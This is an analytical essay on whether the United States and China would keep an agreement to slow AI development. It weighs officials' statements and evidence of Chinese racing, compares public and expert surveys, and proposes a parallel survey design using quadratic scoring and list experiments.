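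A post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, shows the worry about American good faith more clearly. It appeared in early September, shortly before the talks, and many observers took it as a signal of China's conditions. One condition was that the United States must first prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies. This demand suggests that the Chinese government doubts Washington would bind itself, but it could also be an opening bid from a government that expects compliance and wants concessions first.

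### Why public statements are weak evidence of belief

Officials would often say the same thing even if they believed something else, so their statements are weak evidence of what they expect. Bessent defends a policy of fast development and restricted chip exports, and "the Chinese won't pause" is a useful argument for that policy whether or not he is sure of it. The Straits Times suggests that his September remarks were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

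Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose listeners start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that an official privately expects China to refuse a pause. If he does expect it, he will say so in public with probability 0.9. If he doesn't, he will say so anyway with probability 0.7, because his policy needs the argument. After they hear him say it, the chance that he believes it is

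(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56.

The speech moved them by only 6 points. It would have moved them to 0.90 if he had no policy to defend and would have said it only one time in ten when he didn't believe it.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report about a 2017 meeting between Sam Altman of OpenAI and American intelligence officials. Altman claimed that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work.) One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

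Chinese statements in favour of restraint deserve the same scepticism. MIRI, which wants an international agreement, has collected many of them, including Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". Chinese officials may be sincere, but they would probably say much the same if they were not, because restraint would also serve China's interests. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it would benefit from rules that slowed the leader even if it had little fear of AI. Officials who call for global governance through the United Nations are also promoting a forum in which China has a veto.

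Actions can be more informative than statements if they require a sacrifice. The two governments held talks in September, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would continue by November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Neither step slows the development of more powerful AI, so a government that intended to race could have taken both. This makes them only slight evidence that either side would accept a limit that required a sacrifice.

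### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

Specialists disagree about what China is doing now, let alone what it would do if the United States slowed down. Transformer sets out the case that China is not racing. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, is about using AI across the economy and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that the country will "explore" paths to developing it. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power in one project, and Chinese companies invest far less than American ones. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

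These two accounts are not independent. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the claim that American interests have largely constructed the story that China is in an AI race.

The opposing case starts with China's stated ambitions. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. In September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (units of text) from American models, potentially with their government's knowledge. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has said that China "will never allow" any country to dominate AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI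 researcher, argued in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognise the importance of AGI. If he is right, its present calm is not good evidence of how it will act later. He later started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, so he too has an interest in the argument.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as racing. China is plainly racing if that means companies competing to build stronger models with official encouragement, but there is little public evidence that it is racing in the sense of running a state programme to build superintelligence first. The lack of such a programme is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because the US government says it is in a race without having gathered the country's computing power into one project.

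It is harder to tell whether China is unwilling to race or unable to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI explains that because Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, it makes little sense for them to bet everything on scale. If China is holding back for lack of chips, it might speed up as soon as it had them, and could use an American pause to catch up. It would have less reason to do so if it is holding back because it wants AI for factories and hospitals.

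Neither answer gives an estimate of p. If the United States is already racing, China's present conduct is evidence about q. A higher q raises the threshold for p, because the United States could then race alone and win. In the first worked example, the threshold was 50 percent when q was zero, but it is (2 + 0.6)/4, or 65 percent, if there is a 60 percent chance that China will hold back whatever America does. Evidence that China isn't racing therefore supports American restraint only if it also makes Chinese restraint more likely after an American slowdown, or if the American lead would not last.

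## How the surveys compare, and what they cannot measure

The table below sorts the main surveys by the five kinds of question a survey can ask about a rival. "AI" means the survey asked that kind of question about AI. "Other" means it asked only about something else, such as trade or power in general. A dash means no published question fits.

| Survey | Who answered | Date | Perceived lead | Preference | Unconditional expectation | Conditional expectation | Second-order belief |
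|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of AI | 2,000 US adults | June 2018 | AI | AI | AI | – | – |
| YouGov and Rethink Priorities, on a pause | US adults | April 2023 | – | AI | – | – | – |
| America's New Majority Project | 2,000 US voters | May 2024 | – | AI | – | AI | – |
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | 1,040 Americans | June 2024 | – | AI | – | – | – |
| RAND | 2,000 US adults | Spring 2025 | – | AI | – | – | – |
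| Gallup | US adults | 2025 | AI | AI | – | – | – |
| Carnegie Endowment | 1,500 US adults | Nov–Dec 2025 | Other | – | – | – | – |
| Fox News | 1,001 US voters | December 2025 | – | AI | – | – | – |
| Change Research | 2,702 US voters | April 2026 | – | AI | – | – | – |
| Pew Research Center, on the lead | 3,488 US adults | June 2026 | AI | AI | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC | US adults | September 2026 | – | AI | – | – | – |
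| CBS News | 2,051 US adults | September 2026 | – | AI | – | – | – |
| Public First, in Dahlkamp | 18,000 people in 15 countries | Published June 2026 | AI | – | – | – | – |
| Pew Research Center, on trust to regulate | 25 countries, then 12 other places | 2025 and 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| CLAI and CAIEG | 566 people in China | To April 2023 | – | AI | – | – | – |
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 students in Beijing | April 2024 | – | AI | – | – | – |
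| Chicago Council and Carter Center | 1,002 Chinese adults | April–June 2025 | Other | Other | – | – | – |
| CISS | 2,000 Chinese adults | July and Sept 2025 | – | Other | Other | – | – |
| China Pulse | 2,506 Chinese adults | Oct 2025–Jan 2026 | – | Other | Other | – | – |
| CSIS | 79 US experts | December 2025 | – | – | – | Other | Other |
| CFR | 362 experts, mostly in North America | April–June 2026 | – | – | AI | – | – |
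| Metaculus | Volunteer forecasters | June 2026 | – | – | AI | – | – |

Only one of these surveys asked Americans what China would do under an AI agreement, and none asked Chinese people what the United States would do. None asked people what they think others believe about AI. The table omits Pew's question about trust in governments to regulate AI because confidence in a government's competence fits none of the five kinds. Results can mislead even where several surveys covered the same topic. For example, Pew and Public First got opposite answers from Americans about which country leads in AI. Pollsters could add the missing questions, but several problems would make the answers hard to interpret.

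### Answers that people make up on the spot

People who have never thought about an AI agreement can still answer a survey question about one. Most respondents want to be helpful, so they build an answer from whatever comes to mind, such as a recent headline, the previous question or their feelings about a country. In an American experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer gave an opinion when interviewers first asked whether they had one.

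Respondents may answer conditional questions about AI with an opinion they already hold, because a forecast requires them to imagine an American slowdown and then a Chinese reaction to it. When Pew Research Center asked the easier question of which country was more advanced, a third of Americans were unsure. Yet only 9 percent of voters told America's New Majority Project that they didn't know how far to trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. The polls differ in many ways, but the low figure suggests that many voters were giving their existing opinion of the party rather than a forecast about an AI agreement.

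Made-up answers would mostly add noise to a result if they were random, but they can bias it in one direction if everyone relies on the same cue, such as the party's name. Pollsters can look for such answers by asking the same people again a few weeks later, since people who made up an answer will often give a different one. None of the surveys in the table seems to have done this for a question about AI rivalry. Briefing respondents first, as the Program for Public Consultation does, gives them something to base an answer on, but the results then describe what an informed public would think, which may differ from what the public thinks now.

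### Asking for probabilities, and paying for accurate ones

Words such as "likely" and "somewhat" mean different things to different people, including professionals. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Similarly, if 40 percent of survey respondents "somewhat agree" that China would keep a promise, the probability they have in mind could be above or below almost any given threshold.

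Asking for a number from 0 to 100 removes that ambiguity, but some people say 50 when they have no idea. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the US and China were to cooperate on AI safety, about 27 percent of respondents put the chance between 40 and 60 percent, but it is unclear how many of them had thought about it.

People may also give careless or insincere numbers. Economists try to prevent this with a scoring rule, a formula that sets a payment based on the stated probability and what eventually happens. Some formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose one pays r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't, where r is the stated probability. Someone who believes the chance is 0.6 can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = $0.52 from answering 0.6, but $0.60 from answering 1.

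The quadratic rule, which uses the same squared error as the Brier score that forecasters use, avoids this. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. For a person whose real belief is p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is zero when r equals p, so an honest answer has the highest expected payoff. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect 0.76 by reporting 0.6, but only 0.67 by reporting 0.9.

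The rule can score an answer only once the outcome is known. If researchers ask whether China would slow down after an American slowdown, and the United States never slows down, they will never learn who was right. They can promise to pay only if the American slowdown happens. Respondents would still do best by answering honestly, but the incentive would be much weaker. With a stake of $10, a respondent who believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.9 loses 90 cents on average if an American slowdown is certain, but less than 5 cents if it has a 5 percent chance. The payment might also be years away.

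An honest answer can also be about a different slowdown from the one a president is considering. A respondent who thinks the United States would slow down only after an AI disaster that frightened both governments should report a high chance of Chinese restraint after an American slowdown, even if she thinks China would ignore one that began tomorrow. A president deciding what to do tomorrow needs the second estimate. Researchers can get it by describing the circumstances of the slowdown, but the more precisely they describe them, the less likely those circumstances are to occur, and the forecast can be scored only if they do.

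Researchers could instead pay respondents for accurate predictions that can be checked at once, such as the share of Chinese respondents who would want China to slow down if the United States did. This would reward accuracy about Chinese public opinion, though Beijing might not do what the public wants.

### Answers meant to influence policy

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work is threatened by AI. Respondents who guess that someone will use a poll in a political argument can answer strategically. Whatever they actually expect, an American who wants strict rules might say that China would cooperate, and one who wants speed might say that China would cheat, because those answers support the policies they prefer. The pollster would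 then record policy preferences as expectations.

John Bullock and colleagues found that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions shrank sharply when they offered small payments for correct answers, so some of the disagreement seems to have been a show of loyalty. Ordinary voters have little reason to consider the political effect of their answers, since one answer among 2,000 changes a result by only 0.05 percentage points. In the CSIS survey of 79 experts, one answer changed a result by 1.3 points, and the experts probably knew that people in government would read the survey.

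### What list experiments show about China

Chinese respondents may worry about the consequences of a wrong answer. Truex (2025) writes in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* that he has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey. But he and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the regime in surveys. He also cites the concern that some people treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the standard answer.

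Political scientists use list experiments to let people express an opinion without admitting to it. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 Chinese adults into two equal groups. People in the first group see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. Their average is 1.5. The second group does the same with those three statements and a fourth: "The United States would keep an agreement to slow AI development." Their average is 1.9. The researchers attribute the extra 0.4 to the fourth statement and estimate that 40 percent of people agree with it. If only 25 percent agree when asked directly, about 15 percent of the population seems to be hiding that opinion.

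This privacy makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the 40 percent estimate might have a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 2 points if all 2,000 people were asked directly.

Published list experiments in China have mostly measured support for the government, and they give different estimates of how much people conceal their views. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, just after China removed the term limit on its presidency.

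| Opinion | Direct question | List experiment | 95% interval for the list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% | 56–97% |
| Trusts the local government | 72% | 67% | 46–88% |
| Supports removing the term limit | 60% | 37% | 18–57% |

The last row leaves out people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. The intervals are very wide, and the one for trust in the central government includes the 90 percent from the direct question, so these figures alone can't establish that people exaggerated their trust. The evidence of concealment is stronger for the term limit, where the direct figure is just outside the interval.

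According to Nicholson and Huang, a face-to-face survey in 2012–13 found that people overstated their trust in the central government by only 4 points, while two later online studies found gaps of 25 and 28 points on similar questions. Robinson and Tannenberg, who found the 25-point gap, report in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* that self-censorship biased all four of their measures of support for the regime. Truex describes another study in which support for Xi Jinping was about 95 percent when people were asked directly and 65 to 70 percent in a list experiment. Truex concludes that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the party, but that the party still has broad support.

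Part of these gaps may come from the method. *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, a 2022 PONARS Eurasia memo by Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, describes their list experiments in Russia. In January 2015, people shown three politicians' names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same names plus Vladimir Putin's supported 1.92. The difference implied that 81 percent supported Putin, close to the 86 percent who said directly that they did.

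In 2021, the same researchers asked Russians about figures they had no obvious reason to lie about. Support for Fidel Castro was 56 percent in direct answers but 34 percent in the list experiment, and for the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev it was 61 and 39 percent. Respondents may have undercounted when the list was longer. If the same happened in China, people would seem to conceal more than they do. Nicholson and Huang's small gap for local government is slightly reassuring, because their lists for the two levels of government were the same length. However, the interval for that gap is also wide.

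### Whether people conceal their views of the United States

None of these list experiments asked about the United States, so their results can't simply be applied to Chinese expectations of American behaviour. Criticising the Chinese government is risky, so researchers know the likely direction of the bias in answers about it. The safe answer about America is less obvious. Gueorguiev argues in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that hostile comments are safer than friendly ones on the Chinese internet, since censors may remove hostile comments for bad manners but are likely to remove friendly ones for their message. People might therefore exaggerate their distrust of America in surveys. But the Chinese government also calls for cooperation on AI, so a cautious person might exaggerate their support for an agreement.

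China Pulse found that 73 percent of Chinese people see the United States as a threat. If 25 percent of Chinese people concealed their opinion, all in the same direction, the true share could be 48 or 98 percent. Researchers cannot correct the figure without knowing that direction.

Gueorguiev surveyed about 3,000 Chinese internet users in April 2021 and about 2,500 that autumn. In the first survey, 72 percent considered relations with the United States competitive but manageable, and 14 percent thought the two countries were incompatible and destined for conflict. These views are milder than most of what appears on Chinese social media. He also randomly assigned respondents to read different official positions, such as a claim that the East is rising and the West declining, or a rejection of a Cold War mentality. The text they read had no measurable effect on their views of the rivalry.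 It should have had an effect if respondents were looking for the approved answer, although they may already have known the official line. Gueorguiev did not use a list experiment, and his sample was young and well educated.

The same surveys also recorded something close to a second-order belief: what respondents thought motivated Western criticism of China. Nearly 60 percent attributed it to fear of China's rise, and about 25 percent to a desire to contain the country. Someone who thinks America is afraid of China may expect it to race or to welcome an agreement that limits what it fears, but the surveys did not ask which.

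### Limits on foreign surveys and on translation

Foreign researchers can't freely ask people in China the missing questions. The National Bureau of Statistics of China regulates any survey an overseas organisation commissions, funds or helps to carry out. CECC's *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004) reports that officials presented the rules as protection for state secrets and social stability. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that a company needs a permit and then separate approval for each social survey, and that the authorities refuse projects that endanger national unity or sovereignty. Gallup long had difficulty polling the public under such rules and has since closed its three mainland offices, according to The News International's *US consultancy Gallup withdraws from China*.

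Interviewers for the Chicago Council and Carter Center survey phoned from outside China because official approval is "prohibitively complex", according to NORC's *What Chinese Citizens Really Think About Their Country's Global Role* (2025). NORC's researcher believes the answers were sincere, but acknowledges that people interested in public affairs may have been more willing to take part. A call from abroad could also put off cautious people. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs, and weighting can't supply the opinions of people a survey leaves out.

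The need for approval from Chinese officials could also make a matched survey lopsided, because they would presumably object less to a question about whether America would break an AI agreement than to one about whether China would.

Translation can make countries appear to differ when they don't. A Wilson Center project to adapt a Western scale of authoritarian attitudes for China found fault with earlier translations, some of which had shortened the scale. Researchers writing survey questions about AI could have a second translator put the Chinese text back into English, then ask a few people in each country to explain the question in their own words. One person might take "slowing AI" to mean fewer robots in factories, while another might take it to mean a limit on the most powerful new models.

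### Whether officials think like the public

If officials and voters thought alike, polls of the public could partly replace the interviews that officials won't give. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested whether they do by pooling experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He argues, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. He also attributes many differences in their attitudes to how the groups differ in traits such as age, sex and education, rather than to expertise.

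Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined Kertzer's analysis in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. By their account, Kertzer compared how much each experiment changed the responses of elites and citizens, and only 19 of his 162 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups. In five experiments by Curtis Bram, local politicians and state legislators were about as willing as members of the public to entrench their own party's power.

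This research weakens the assumption that officials reason differently from other people, but two groups can react alike to news and still hold different beliefs. Suppose that news of inspections raises the average estimate of the chance that China will comply by 15 points in both groups, from 20 to 35 percent among officials and from 45 to 60 percent among voters. If everyone's threshold for favouring restraint is a 50 percent chance of compliance, a typical voter would now favour restraint and a typical official would still favour racing. Small samples can also hide differences between the groups. In an experiment on 80 officials, half of whom read each text, the measured effect could have a margin of error of about 22 points.

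Decision-makers also know things the public doesn't, including intelligence reports, the other side's private statements, and their own government's plans. Averages are of limited use because so few people make the decisions. If five people in Beijing would decide whether to keep an AI agreement, the average view of 500 Chinese officials could be a poor guide to what those five would do. Researchers can seldom question serving leaders, but they can interview people who have recently left office and ask them in confidence for probability estimates.

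### A survey that would measure the missing belief

Researchers could fill the empty columns by putting the same questions to about 3,000 adults in each country during the same weeks. Parts of this design have already worked. In China Data Lab's *Parallel Survey 2020 Wave 1*, American respondents learned that people in China were answering the same survey and that each American had a randomly chosen Chinese counterpart. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports experiments on a very sensitive subject, the use of force against Taiwan and elsewhere, with 4,008 Chinese respondents in 2022 and 3,193 in 2023.

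The main question would measure what respondents expect to happen under a stated condition. In the American version below, each respondent would see one randomly chosen option from each pair of brackets.

> Suppose the United States and China agree not to train AI systems more powerful than today's for two years. [The United States would start six months before China. / China would start six months before the United States. / Both would start on the same day.] [International inspectors could visit any large data centre in either country. / Neither country could inspect the other.] How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that China would be keeping to the limit one year after its own start date?

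A second question would ask what the other side expects.

> Now think of the officials in Beijing who decide China's AI policy. How likely would they think it is, from 0 to 100 percent, that the United States would be keeping to the limit one year after its own start date?

In the Chinese version, the two countries would swap places. The options make six versions of the agreement, and about 500 people in each country would read each version. If the answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect of inspections on the average answer would have a margin of error of about 2 points, since researchers could compare all 1,500 people who read about inspectors with the 1,500 who did not. The margin for the effect of who starts first would be about 3 points.

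Respondents would also estimate the probability that China would limit its AI if the United States refused to. This probability, q, is part of the threshold calculation when governments can respond to each other. Respondents would then give the lowest probability of Chinese compliance at which they would want the United States to sign. With this threshold belief from each respondent, researchers could count how many expected enough Chinese compliance to support restraint, without inventing payoffs.

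Researchers could pay respondents a small bonus, calculated with the quadratic rule, for predicting what share of people in the other country would want to sign. They would know that share as soon as both surveys closed. In China, a separate group could answer the compliance question as a list experiment, with a yes-or-no statement because a list can't record a probability. Asking some people in both countries again a month later would show how many had made up their first answer.

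The survey would still exclude the leaders who would make the decision, and it would measure opinion only in the month it was run. Someone who puts Chinese compliance at 60 percent in a calm month might say 20 percent after an accusation of cheating. The survey would also cover only one kind of agreement, so the answers might not apply to a cap on computing power or a deal that exempted military systems. It could measure how much each public trusts the other country, but not whether that trust is justified, because ordinary people in China know little more than Americans do about what Beijing would do in secret.
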